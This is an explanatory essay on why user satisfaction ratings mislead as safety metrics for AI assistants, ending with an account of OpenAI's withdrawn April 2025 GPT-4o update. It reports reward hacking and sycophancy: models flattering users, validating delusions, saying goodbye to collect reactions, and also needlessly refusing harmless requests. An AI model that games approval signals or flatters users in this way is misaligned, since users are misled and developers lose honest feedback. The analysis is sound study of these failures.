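# Why user comfort and satisfaction scores mislead as safety metrics for AI assistants

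## What user ratings record and how developers use them

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers questions, gives advice and carries out tasks in conversation. Developers collect ratings, choices between answers and survey replies to learn whether people like the answers. A satisfaction score is any number from this feedback that measures how much users liked an answer or an assistant. Developers use these scores in training new models and in deciding what to release.

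Satisfaction scores sometimes reflect safety, because users who dislike a harmful response may rate it poorly. But users can also like an answer that is wrong or that helps with something dangerous, and dislike a badly needed correction. How far the scores can stand in for safety depends on what they record and how developers use them.

### Four signals

Most assistants show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons next to an answer, which users can click if they choose. A click records whether the user approved, but not why. Sometimes it is also unclear what the user was rating. In the feedback data that *Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses from Anthropic's assistant Claude, for example, a rating applies to a whole conversation, which may include both good and bad answers.

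In a side-by-side choice, a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Ordinary users make many of these choices. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) describes a memo in which the head of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, asked staff for "better use of user signals". Extracts from the article on ziyunli's notes page mention head-to-head comparisons that ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. The memo also set a goal of topping LM Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks competing models by the same kind of vote, as *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* (Tangermann) reports. Developers also pay trained annotators to choose. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotators at Meta, whose chat characters run on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, rank pairs of replies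 by how engaging they are. A side-by-side choice shows only which answer the person liked more, and both answers may be bad.

In surveys, people rate an assistant as a whole, often long after any particular conversation. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) computed a net satisfaction score for each platform, the percentage of respondents who were extremely satisfied minus the percentage who were dissatisfied. Gemini scored −4.5% and Meta's Llama −19.0%, while average satisfaction with the top three platforms was almost identical. Developers can use scores this coarse to rank products, but not to find a particular answer that went wrong.

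Developers measure the return rate, the share of users who come back within a day or a week, from usage logs, so users don't need to click anything. It measures use, but developers often treat it as a sign of satisfaction. OpenAI explains in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly because returning shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Daily and weekly return rates became key measures of ChatGPT's success, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a New York Times investigation.

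Some evidence suggests that users who like an assistant's responses are more likely to return to it. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined whether new users of Meta's assistant were still active in the second week. A thumbs-up ratio ten percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 5% higher odds of staying, and a thumbs-down ratio ten points higher with 7% lower odds. These correlations are modest, and people also return out of habit or because they depend on the assistant.

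### The thumbs positivity rate

Developers usually condense thumbs ratings into a single percentage:

thumbs positivity rate = thumbs-up ratings ÷ (thumbs-up ratings + thumbs-down ratings)

Suppose an assistant holds 10,000 conversations and users rate 100 of them, 80 up and 20 down. The positivity rate is 80%, but it leaves out the 9,900 conversations that nobody rated. The share of all conversations that pleased the user could be anywhere from 0.8%, if all the unrated ones displeased the user, to 99.8%, if they all pleased the user.

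The example is close to practice. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) examined a chat assistant for programmers and found thumbs ratings on about 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations. Han and colleagues at Meta worked with a heart-shaped "Love" reaction that users gave to roughly one message in a thousand. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), Xu, Ju and colleagues report that ratings were much more common on an earlier Meta research chatbot, where 19% of conversations contained at least one. The people who click are also not a random sample of users. The hearts clustered in companionship chats, recommendations and personal writing.

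### From a rating to a trained model

Developers use satisfaction scores as preference data, as a direct reward, and as evidence in tests before an assistant's release.

Preference data are records of which of two answers a person preferred. Developers use them to train a preference model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number predicting how well people will like that answer. The standard recipe, which Nie and colleagues follow, is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. If the preference model gives answer A the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

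P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The calculation doesn't include the reasons for those choices. If people tend to pick the answer that agrees with them, agreement raises an answer's score, just as accuracy would.

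The next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains the assistant to give answers that score well with people or with a preference model. The assistant writes several answers to a prompt, the preference model scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely. This cycle repeats over many prompts. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. They also combine several rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers among the things the company weighs.

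A simpler way to use a preference model is best-of-N sampling, in which developers draw N answers to the same prompt and keep the one with the highest score. Because the assistant itself doesn't change, comparing the winning answers with the rest is a convenient way to see what the preference model rewards. The method can also produce training data. Nie and colleagues generate a batch of candidate replies to each prompt, keep the best one if its score clears a threshold, and train the next version on the replies they kept.

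Developers can also use user feedback as a reward without comparing answers. Han and colleagues trained a model on a million examples to predict the probability that a reply would receive a heart reaction, then used that probability as a reward alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the ChatGPT update that it withdrew in April 2025.

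Nie and colleagues decided against using predicted thumbs-ups this way because of how people click. Users tended to skip the thumbs-up when the assistant asked a clarifying question and to click it when the assistant gave a concrete answer, so a model trained on their clicks favoured wordy answers over questions. Users also clicked at the end of conversations, where thanks and compliments are common, so the model also favoured flattery. The team kept the predictions only as an additional score for ranking candidate replies.

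The last step, shortly before release, is an A/B test. The developer randomly gives some users the new version and others the old one, then compares their ratings and behaviour. At Meta, Nie and colleagues typically gave each version 10% of traffic for a week and measured how many people used the chat characters and how much they used them. In its tests, OpenAI compares thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns.

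These differences can be small in absolute terms. Of the models Han and colleagues tested, the one trained most strongly on hearts raised the rate of hearts by 28%. With a starting rate of one in a thousand, that is an increase from 1,000 to about 1,280 hearts per million prompts. The result is statistically solid, but it provides no information about the roughly 998,720 prompts that drew no heart.

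### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, which *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces to a 1984 work by Goodhart, holds that a measure can stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. Training a model to raise a score strengthens whatever raises the score, including things unrelated to the quality the score was meant to track.

In the heart experiment, messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, because people often leave one when they sign off. As the weight on predicted hearts increased, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% and then to 2.8%. The version with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who had not finished. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Users gave more hearts, but the model's helpfulness score fell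 by 4% at the lower weight and by 16% at the higher one.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, put a curve to the effect. They optimised answers against one reward model and checked them with a second, the "gold" model, which stood in for true human judgment. For best-of-N sampling, the gain in the gold score followed

gain = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from the original model's, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. For small d the gain grows almost in proportion to d. It peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at d = α/β. Beyond that point, choosing answers by the first model's score leaves them worse than no selection at all, by the standard the score was supposed to represent. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws a practical lesson from this work: a high reward score is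 not enough, and developers need fresh human judgments and separate safety tests as well.

Meta ran into the problem in production. The reward model scored the twelfth version of its chat characters higher than the previous version on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic. Successful versions typically have a win rate of 50 to 65%. But in the A/B test, users engaged 2.9% less with the new version than with the old one. Nie and colleagues now treat an unusually high win rate as a warning. They could see the failure because they also measured engagement, which the training had not directly optimized.

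### When a rating could track safety

A safety metric must get worse when an assistant's answers put the user or other people at greater risk. A satisfaction score can do this only if users notice and dislike the harm when they rate the answer.

User ratings can miss harm in three ways. A patient who asks about a drug interaction and gets a fluent but mistaken answer has no way to notice the error. Someone who takes bad advice about a lawsuit may find out months after clicking thumbs-up. A user who wants help harassing a former partner will be pleased to get it, since the harm falls on someone else. Of these, later measurement could most easily catch the delayed harm. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) proposes asking consenting users again after days or weeks. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), in its survey of instruments, separates scales of user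 satisfaction from scales of well-being, which measure how a person is doing rather than how much they liked the product.

Even where the condition holds, rare harms barely move an average. In the earlier example of 10,000 conversations and 100 ratings, suppose a new version gives dangerous advice in ten of the conversations, and all ten users notice and are angry. If they rate as often as everyone else, one time in a hundred, they would add about 0.1 thumbs-downs on average. If they rate ten times as often, they would add about one. Even then, the positivity rate would drop by less than a percentage point, and with only 100 ratings, chance alone moves it by about four points between samples. The formula also counts a thumbs-down for dangerous advice the same as one for a dull recipe.

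The third part of the condition, disliking the harm, is especially unreliable for two kinds of behaviour. Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. People often enjoy it, so it can raise the score even when it does harm. Friction is anything in an answer that the user may find unwelcome, such as a correction, a disagreement, a refusal or a probing question. It can lower the score even when it protects someone. Han and colleagues found that their heart model sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores because users rarely respond well to being refused. Filtering the training data helped only slightly, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

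### What satisfaction scores are good for

The scores still have uses. Users can judge well whether an answer was clear, addressed the question and met their need, and they can often spot an error in a field they know. In its account of its failed update, OpenAI still defends the thumbs-down, which it says "usually means something went wrong".

Xu and colleagues recorded why people gave the research chatbot a thumbs-down. Nonsensical and off-topic replies accounted for nearly nine in ten thumbs-downs, and inappropriate replies for about one in twenty, so the button did detect plain malfunctions. The low figure for inappropriate replies may mean that they were rare or that users tolerated them. The data also date from 2022, when chatbots produced nonsense far more often than they do now.

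Feedback from people also helps correct over-refusal, which is refusing harmless requests. Nie and colleagues had annotators flag needless refusals as they judged replies, and used the results to adjust later versions. On prompts from real users, such refusals fell from over 20% of replies to under 5%. Ignoring such complaints would make an assistant worse and probably no safer.

Han and colleagues found that hearts correlated positively with helpfulness and negatively with safety. This is roughly what one would expect from users who can tell immediately when an answer is unhelpful and who seldom respond favorably to refusals.

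## When an unwelcome answer is the right one

A thumbs-down on a correction may mean that the assistant was wrong to correct the user, or that it was right and the user didn't like it. To tell which, a developer needs a standard that doesn't come from the ratings. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published one, a set of rules for how their assistants should behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, revised on October 29, 2026, and Anthropic's is its constitution, from January 2026.

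### What the two companies ask of their assistants

OpenAI built its current Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to what people intend, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. The model should approach questions objectively. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users can ask it to argue for one side, but it shouldn't take a side just because it guesses they want to hear it. OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed style rules and now lets style follow people's preferences. A user's taste can therefore shape how an answer sounds, but should have much less influence on what it claims.

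OpenAI's version from a year earlier (2025) has a rule headed "Don't be sycophantic". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice, so the older wording is still a fair guide. Under the rule, the content of a factual answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question. The assistant may sympathise with a user's view but may not adopt it just to agree. When users show their own work, it should give constructive criticism and not act as "a sponge that doles out praise". One example concerns a haiku with the wrong number of syllables. Both sample replies are warm, but OpenAI approves only the one that mentions the missing 5-7-5 pattern.

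In the same document, OpenAI ranks answers by how well they handle uncertainty. A confident right answer comes first, then a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and finally a confident wrong one. A user who can't spot the error might well put the confident wrong answer near the top.

Under the 2025 rules, the assistant follows instructions unless they fall into certain categories, such as requests for help with a violent act. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) describes a similar arrangement in the new version, where most rules are defaults that users and developers can change and firm limits apply only where people need protection.

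The new version also covers the user's longer-term interests. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails to use its abilities where people most need them. For example, the model can point out to someone about to send an angry email that they might regret it later. But it may not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually want as a decision the user has already made.

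Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) aims for an assistant that is "exceptionally helpful while also being honest, thoughtful, and caring about the world". Claude should avoid unsafe, unethical and deceptive actions, and praising a plan it can see won't work would be deceptive. Anthropic also asks Claude to consider what users want right now and their well-being. TechCrunch's *Anthropic revises Claude’s ‘Constitution,’ and hints at chatbot consciousness* quotes a passage that explains well-being as "the long-term flourishing of the user and not just their immediate interests".

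OpenAI and Anthropic differ over how much the model should decide for itself. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a chain of command that includes the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI's goal is to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own, because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. Anthropic wants Claude itself to care about the world. The two approaches probably lead to the same answer in most everyday exchanges. They are more likely to diverge when a user knowingly chooses something bad for them, since an assistant that must weigh the user's flourishing has more reason to object a second time.

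Neither document reliably describes what the models do. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, and *SpecEval* (2025) reports significant gaps between developers' rules and their models' behaviour. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's own tests of how well models follow its rules.

### Comfort and appropriateness

Both companies expect their assistants to cause some friction. Friction is appropriate when the facts or the stakes justify it and the assistant is no harsher than necessary. It is needless when nothing justifies it, as when the assistant refuses a harmless request or contradicts a user who is right. Comfortable answers can also be justified or unjustified, which gives four combinations.

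| | Comfortable for the user | Uncomfortable for the user |
|---|---|---|
| **Appropriate** | A user asks whether 350°F is about 177°C. It is, and the assistant confirms it. | A user is proud of a business plan that shows a profit only because of a multiplication error. The assistant points out the error. |
| **Inappropriate** | A user who cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive them. The assistant is sure she will, if they are truly sorry. | A user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The assistant replies only that it can't answer. |

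The 2025 Spec lists both exchanges in the bottom row as violations. For the first user, OpenAI approves a reply that expresses sympathy, admits that nobody can predict the girlfriend's answer and offers to talk about rebuilding trust. For the pill bottle, the assistant should explain that it can't read the label and ask for the name of the medicine. OpenAI also rejects a third reply, in which the assistant guesses that the pill is ibuprofen. That reply would probably please the user most but is the most dangerous of the three.

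A satisfaction score measures whether users welcome an answer, but a safety metric has to measure whether the answer is right. Suppose an update makes an assistant praise faulty business plans that it used to correct. Its answers were unwelcome but right, and now they are welcome but wrong, so the score rises. The score also rises if the update instead makes the assistant help with harmless questions it used to refuse. A developer who sees only the increase can't tell which of these happened.

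### Four tests for appropriate friction

Placing an uncomfortable answer in the right row requires reading the answer itself. Four questions, drawn mostly from the companies' rules, help.

1. Is the objection true, and does it matter for what the user is trying to do?
2. Would the answer change if only the user's stated wish changed? It shouldn't.
3. Would the user endorse the answer later, with the facts in hand?
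4. Is the answer no harsher than its content requires?

The test of truth and importance draws on OpenAI's 2025 definition of lying, which includes deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. The changed-wish test generalises OpenAI's rule that phrasing shouldn't alter the facts. The endorsement test builds on the example of the angry email. The harshness test is based on the difference between what an answer claims and how it sounds.

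### Three cases

Suppose a user plans a coffee subscription business with 400 customers, each paying £30 a month for a box that costs £18 to fill and post. Rent and wages come to £5,500 a month. The user has miscalculated the monthly cost of the boxes as £5,200 instead of £7,200, so the plan shows a monthly profit of £1,300 when the business would lose £700. The user is proud of the plan and asks only for help with the wording of the introduction.

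The assistant should still mention the error. Anyone can check the multiplication, and the error makes a loss look like a profit, so the objection is both true and important. The correct figure is £7,200 whether the user asks for praise or for a merciless critique. Someone about to sign a lease would almost certainly be glad later to have been told. To keep the correction no harsher than necessary, the assistant can give the right figure and show that either 459 customers at the current price or a price of £31.75 with 400 customers would close the gap, without commenting on the user's carelessness. If the error had been £4 in the yearly stationery budget, the objection would be just as true but hardly worth more than a passing remark.

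A quarrel is harder, because the assistant gets only one side. Suppose a user writes that her sister missed her birthday dinner, that she called the sister selfish, and that the sister hung up. She later mentions that the sister had messaged that afternoon to say her child was ill, and she asks the assistant to agree that her sister was out of line. Agreeing would be social sycophancy, which means affirming the user's actions, self-image or framing. Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 25% of Claude conversations about relationships, according to a passage the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog.

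The assistant can't know who was right overall, so it can't truthfully rule for or against the user. It can truthfully point out that, by the user's own account, her sister had a serious reason and gave notice. A slightly stronger form of the changed-wish test is useful here: would the assistant judge the same events the same way if the sister had described them and asked for agreement? If it would side with whichever sister is typing, neither learns anything from its answer. It is less certain than with the business plan that the user would later endorse the objection, since she may never see the quarrel differently. The assistant can keep the reply gentle by acknowledging that it hurts when someone misses a birthday dinner, which is true and doesn't require condemning the sister.

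In the third case, a user has lost a promotion to a colleague and wants an anonymous email accusing her of theft. The user admits that the accusation is invented. The assistant should decline, even if the user pleads or insists, because a false accusation could get the colleague fired. If the user had really seen the colleague take money, the assistant could help write an accurate report. The changed-wish test holds such facts fixed and varies only what the user wants.

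The endorsement test works badly here. A user who stays angry might never approve of the refusal, but it would still be right because the colleague bears the harm. When an answer affects someone outside the conversation, that person's interests must count too. OpenAI's values of care and minimising harm cover this, since they require the model to consider foreseeable consequences and the circumstances of those affected. Anthropic asks Claude to be helpful to society as well as to the people it works with. The refusal need not be harsh. The assistant can decline in two sentences and offer to help the user ask for feedback on the promotion decision. How users rate even a well-written refusal is a separate matter.

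### When two tests conflict

Mowshowitz criticises many of the new Spec's examples because their answers are too obvious to teach anything about difficult cases. A more difficult example might involve a user who has an hour left before entering a short story in a competition at midnight. The story has a slow middle section that would take days to fix. The user asks for encouragement and explicitly asks for no criticism.

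If the user had wanted a critique, the assistant would have mentioned the slow middle section. It omits this criticism only because the user wants something else, so the answer fails the changed-wish test. But it seems to pass the endorsement test. After seeing a full list of the story's weaknesses, the user might still be glad the assistant didn't raise them an hour before a deadline, when it was too late to fix them.

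It is reasonable to apply the changed-wish test to the assistant's claims and let the user decide which subjects it raises. The assistant may talk only about the story's strengths, provided they are real, but if the user asks whether the story is sure to win, it must not say yes. This fits the 2025 Spec, which lets a user lift the default rules against lying and sycophancy by an explicit instruction but not by a hint. But if the story is 300 words over the competition's limit, the assistant should mention this despite the request, perhaps after asking whether the user wants to hear about one practical problem. The user can fix the length within the hour and would probably be furious to learn that the assistant had noticed and kept quiet.

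### Discomfort that points to a fault

Often users are uncomfortable because the assistant has made a mistake, such as misreading the request. In another of OpenAI's 2025 examples, a user writing a satirical article asks for made-up government statistics, and the assistant rightly invents some. Refusing because the numbers are false would mistake satire for deception. Unnecessary questions can also give users good reason to be annoyed. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the assistant should assume they mean the city in New York and mention the assumption, rather than first asking whether they mean New York or Minnesota.

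Lecturing is a fault even when everything in the lecture is true. If the assistant refuses to write the false accusation and then adds three paragraphs on workplace ethics, the refusal is still right, but the answer is harsher than it needs to be. Coldness is also a fault. Telling the user who cheated only "I can't predict that" would be accurate but unkind. Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI played down kindness and love of humanity, which he doesn't consider matters of style, when it cut what it regards as style guidance.

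An assistant can also disagree for the sake of it, perhaps because its developer trained it too hard against flattery. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user calls a short definition of the US electoral college "kind of bad". OpenAI rejects a reply that calls the definition great and suggests no changes, and also one that accepts the complaint but criticizes the definition only vaguely. The approved reply calls the definition accurate and short, and lists what a longer one could add. An assistant that just disagreed more often would do no better than a flatterer on the changed-wish test, because its answers would still depend on the user's opinion, but in the opposite direction.

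The thumbs-down is deserved in all these cases, and a developer who blamed every low rating on users' dislike of the truth would miss that.

### The autonomy objection

Adults are entitled to comfort, and few people think anyone should stop them from choosing friends who take their side or films that end well. If millions of users prefer a gentler, more agreeable assistant, a developer who overrules their ratings, supposedly for their own good, is being paternalistic. The developer also has a commercial stake in the outcome and no special insight into how other people should live. OpenAI takes this worry seriously, warning in the passage about the angry email that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines that person's agency.

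One reply is that a rating is seldom a decision about the matter at stake. The coffee seller who gives a thumbs-up to a flattering answer hasn't chosen to lose £700 a month, because nobody has told them about the loss. If the assistant corrects the figure, they can still open the business, knowing about the loss.

People also choose differently in the moment and on reflection. Someone who has written an angry email wants to send it now but may wish tomorrow that someone had asked whether it was wise. Respect for autonomy doesn't settle which of these two preferences should count. OpenAI's approach is to help the user think and then leave the decision to them, so the assistant mentions the likely regret once, then helps send the email if the user still wants to. This avoids most of the paternalism, though the assistant still has to judge which regrets are worth mentioning.

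Developers can't learn what users endorse on reflection just by waiting longer to ask them. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawn ChatGPT update, OpenAI promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. That would help with delayed harms, but a user who never discovers an error can stay satisfied for years, which is why the endorsement test is based on what users would endorse if they had the facts.

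When developers train on ratings, one user's liking for agreement also changes the answers that everyone else receives, including people who wanted an honest opinion. Individual settings and explicit requests avoid this problem because each user decides only for themselves. In the same statement, OpenAI promised users more control over how ChatGPT behaves. The user's autonomy is not a reason to help with the false accusation, since the user has no right to decide what happens to the colleague's job.

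The objection is strongest when users know the facts, risk only their own interests and ask outright for support. For example, someone who has worked out their finances, decided to leave a secure job to paint and asked for encouragement doesn't need another warning about money, and would probably be right to give one a thumbs-down.

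## The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that constantly flattered users, although the company's Model Spec already prohibited flattery, as Fortune pointed out at the time. The update reached all users on April 25, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. Its satisfaction scores had been favourable, but some of the company's own testers had doubts about it. OpenAI published a detailed account on May 2. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), published that November, described the events inside the company, based on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

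### What went into the update

The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI had launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and regularly adjusted its personality and helpfulness. For each update, engineers tested many small training changes separately, then combined them in one model. The April version included changes to how the model learned from user feedback, how it used its memory of earlier conversations, and how recent its data were.

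One change was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the primary reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company didn't publish the weight of each reward, but invented numbers can show how such a shift might work. Suppose an honest answer about a user's business idea scores 8 on the primary reward and 5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9.

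| Weight on primary reward | Weight on user approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 70% | 30% | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| 60% | 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

Training pushes the model towards whichever answer has the higher total reward. If two changes each move ten points of weight from the primary reward to user approval, the honest answer stays ahead after either change alone, but the flattering answer is ahead after both. OpenAI describes a similar pattern, in which each of its changes "had looked beneficial individually". It also found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

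Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. Before April, engineers had already trained GPT-4o on users' choices between side-by-side responses, a method known internally as "local user preference optimization", according to Schechner and colleagues. Early versions trained heavily this way did little better on internal tests of science and reasoning, but users liked the model. Engineers kept using the method for later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe.

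### The version called HH

For the April update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o and kept the handful with the best scores on intelligence and safety tests. They then compared these versions in an A/B test with some users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that a version known internally as HH was the clear winner. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

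If people enjoy flattery, it can raise both the preference score and the return rate. The return rate was therefore a weak check on the preference score, even though the two seem to be separate good results, based on people's choices and their behavior.

### What each release check could see

OpenAI used four kinds of check before releasing an update. One was offline evaluation, which scores a model's answers to fixed sets of prompts. OpenAI's offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Such tests can show that an update has made a model worse at algebra, but they can reveal flattery only if someone writes prompts that invite it, such as a bad plan from a proud user, and scores the replies for empty praise. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process, and its offline results generally looked good. Hill and Valentino-DeVries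 note that Anthropic had already developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

Expert testing, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check", did detect the problem. Experienced staff talk to the new model at length and judge whether it behaves as the Model Spec intends. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Testers can notice a fault that nobody thought to measure, but they see too few conversations to estimate how often it occurs, and their impressions are hard to weigh against a percentage.

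The two accounts differ on how clearly these testers identified the fault. OpenAI says its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, but some were more worried about a change in tone and style, and some felt the model was "slightly off". Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion never became a formal objection.

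Safety evaluations could block a launch. They mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers to questions about subjects such as suicide and health. It had tests for deception and invented facts, but used them mainly to track progress over time. For its most advanced models, it also checked whether they could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. These tests can show whether a model gives dangerous help to someone who asks for it, but they are much less likely to detect a model that agrees with a sincere, mistaken user. In one case that Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe, ChatGPT told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet. That conversation could happen without the recruiter being malicious or asking for forbidden information.

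The A/B test was the only check that involved ordinary users. It showed OpenAI that people liked HH, but not whether they liked it because it explained things better or because it praised them more. It also gave little evidence of how people would feel after months of use. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how users' interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Someone who enjoys compliments at first may later find them irritating or come to depend on them.

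### The decision to launch

OpenAI then had to decide whether some testers' subjective doubts were reason enough to hold back an update with good evaluation and A/B test results. It released the update because the users who had tried it liked it. In its May 2 account, the company calls this "the wrong call" and says the testers had noticed something important that its metrics did not show.

The decision to release the update may have looked more reasonable at the time. Testers who examine a model's tone all day often feel that something is slightly wrong. OpenAI doesn't say how many earlier versions raised similar doubts and turned out fine. If there were many, blocking every such version would have kept useful improvements from users.

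OpenAI could have measured the problem before deciding whether to follow the testers' judgment. If the Model Behavior team already suspected sycophancy, staff could have written a few hundred prompts containing weak plans and false claims, given them to both HH and the previous version, and compared the replies. That would probably have taken days, and it would have given managers a measure of the fault the testers had noticed.

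### Complaints and rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". Complaints followed immediately. VentureBeat (2025) reported that ChatGPT uncritically praised virtually any idea a user had. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Another user asked whether they were one of the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live. ChatGPT answered that they might be closer to it than they realised, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima in February 2026.

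OpenAI watched the reaction for two days. Late on Sunday it tried to reduce the flattery quickly by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began returning all users to the previous version, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

Within a weekend, vocal users had therefore exposed a fault that had counted in the update's favour in the A/B test. Unlike people who only gave a thumbs rating, they explained what was wrong, posted the replies that had annoyed them and invented absurd questions to see how far the model would go. Anyone could read a post about the cereal café and try something similar. One striking example was enough to show the fault, whereas the same conversation would have been only one click among very many in a thumbs positivity rate.

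Public complaints are best at revealing faults that users notice and dislike, but some of the people most affected by ChatGPT's flattery were delighted with it. In March, a month before the update, Altman and other leaders had received a wave of emails about extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT. The senders felt that it understood them as no person had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told the Times that these emails first alerted OpenAI to the new behaviour. The senders would presumably have given the conversations a thumbs-up, so the problem was visible only in what they wrote.

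### Why the average missed the danger

Rare harms barely move an average, and a small improvement elsewhere can hide them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 in every 1,000 conversations with the old version is harmful, perhaps because the assistant encourages a delusion, and that the new version raises this to 3 in 1,000. Every user rates every conversation. Users approve of 85% of the harmful conversations, since encouragement is pleasant, and approval of ordinary conversations rises from 80% to 81%.

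If h is the share of harmful conversations, a is the approval of ordinary ones and b is the approval of harmful ones, then

score = (1 − h) × a + h × b

For the old version, this gives 0.999 × 80% + 0.001 × 85%, or 80.0%. For the new version, it gives 0.997 × 81% + 0.003 × 85%, or 81.0%. The developer sees a one-point improvement. If users always recognised the harm, b would be zero and every harmful conversation would get a thumbs-down.

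| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations per 1,000 | 1 | 3 |
| Approval of ordinary conversations | 80% | 81% |
| Score if users like 85% of harmful conversations | 80.0% | 81.0% |
| Score if users dislike every harmful conversation | 79.9% | 80.8% |

The score still rises by almost a point. Even if every user objected, it would fall below its old level only if more than 13 in 1,000 conversations were harmful, over thirteen times the original rate.

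Now suppose that approval of ordinary conversations had stayed at 80%. If users disliked every harmful conversation, tripling the share of harmful conversations from 0.1% to 0.3% would lower the score by 0.16 percentage points. A developer would need about 500,000 ratings of each version for a drop that small to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for telling a real change from chance. But someone who read 10,000 conversations with each version would expect to find about 10 harmful ones with the old version and 30 with the new one, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

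An average can therefore miss rare harm, even when users dislike it. Rare harm still matters at ChatGPT's scale. In April 2025, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If each had one conversation a week, two more harmful conversations per 1,000 would add a million a week.

The invented rates are fairly close to some real ones. After August 2025, OpenAI's safety staff analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. Another 0.15% showed "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT". These figures include everyone who showed such signs, whatever the cause, so they don't measure harm by ChatGPT. Mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because far more people are prone to delusional thinking.

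### What OpenAI promised

On May 2, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality issues, as possible reasons to block a launch. It could block one based on rough measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B results looked good. Under this rule, the Model Behavior team's doubts could have stopped the release of HH.

OpenAI also said it would give hands-on testing more weight and add sycophancy tests to its release process. Its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with major models, have since included sycophancy figures. For some updates, it planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would comment on a version before launch. Volunteers can explain what bothers them, but they probably like the assistant more than most users do and may overlook problems that affect more vulnerable people.

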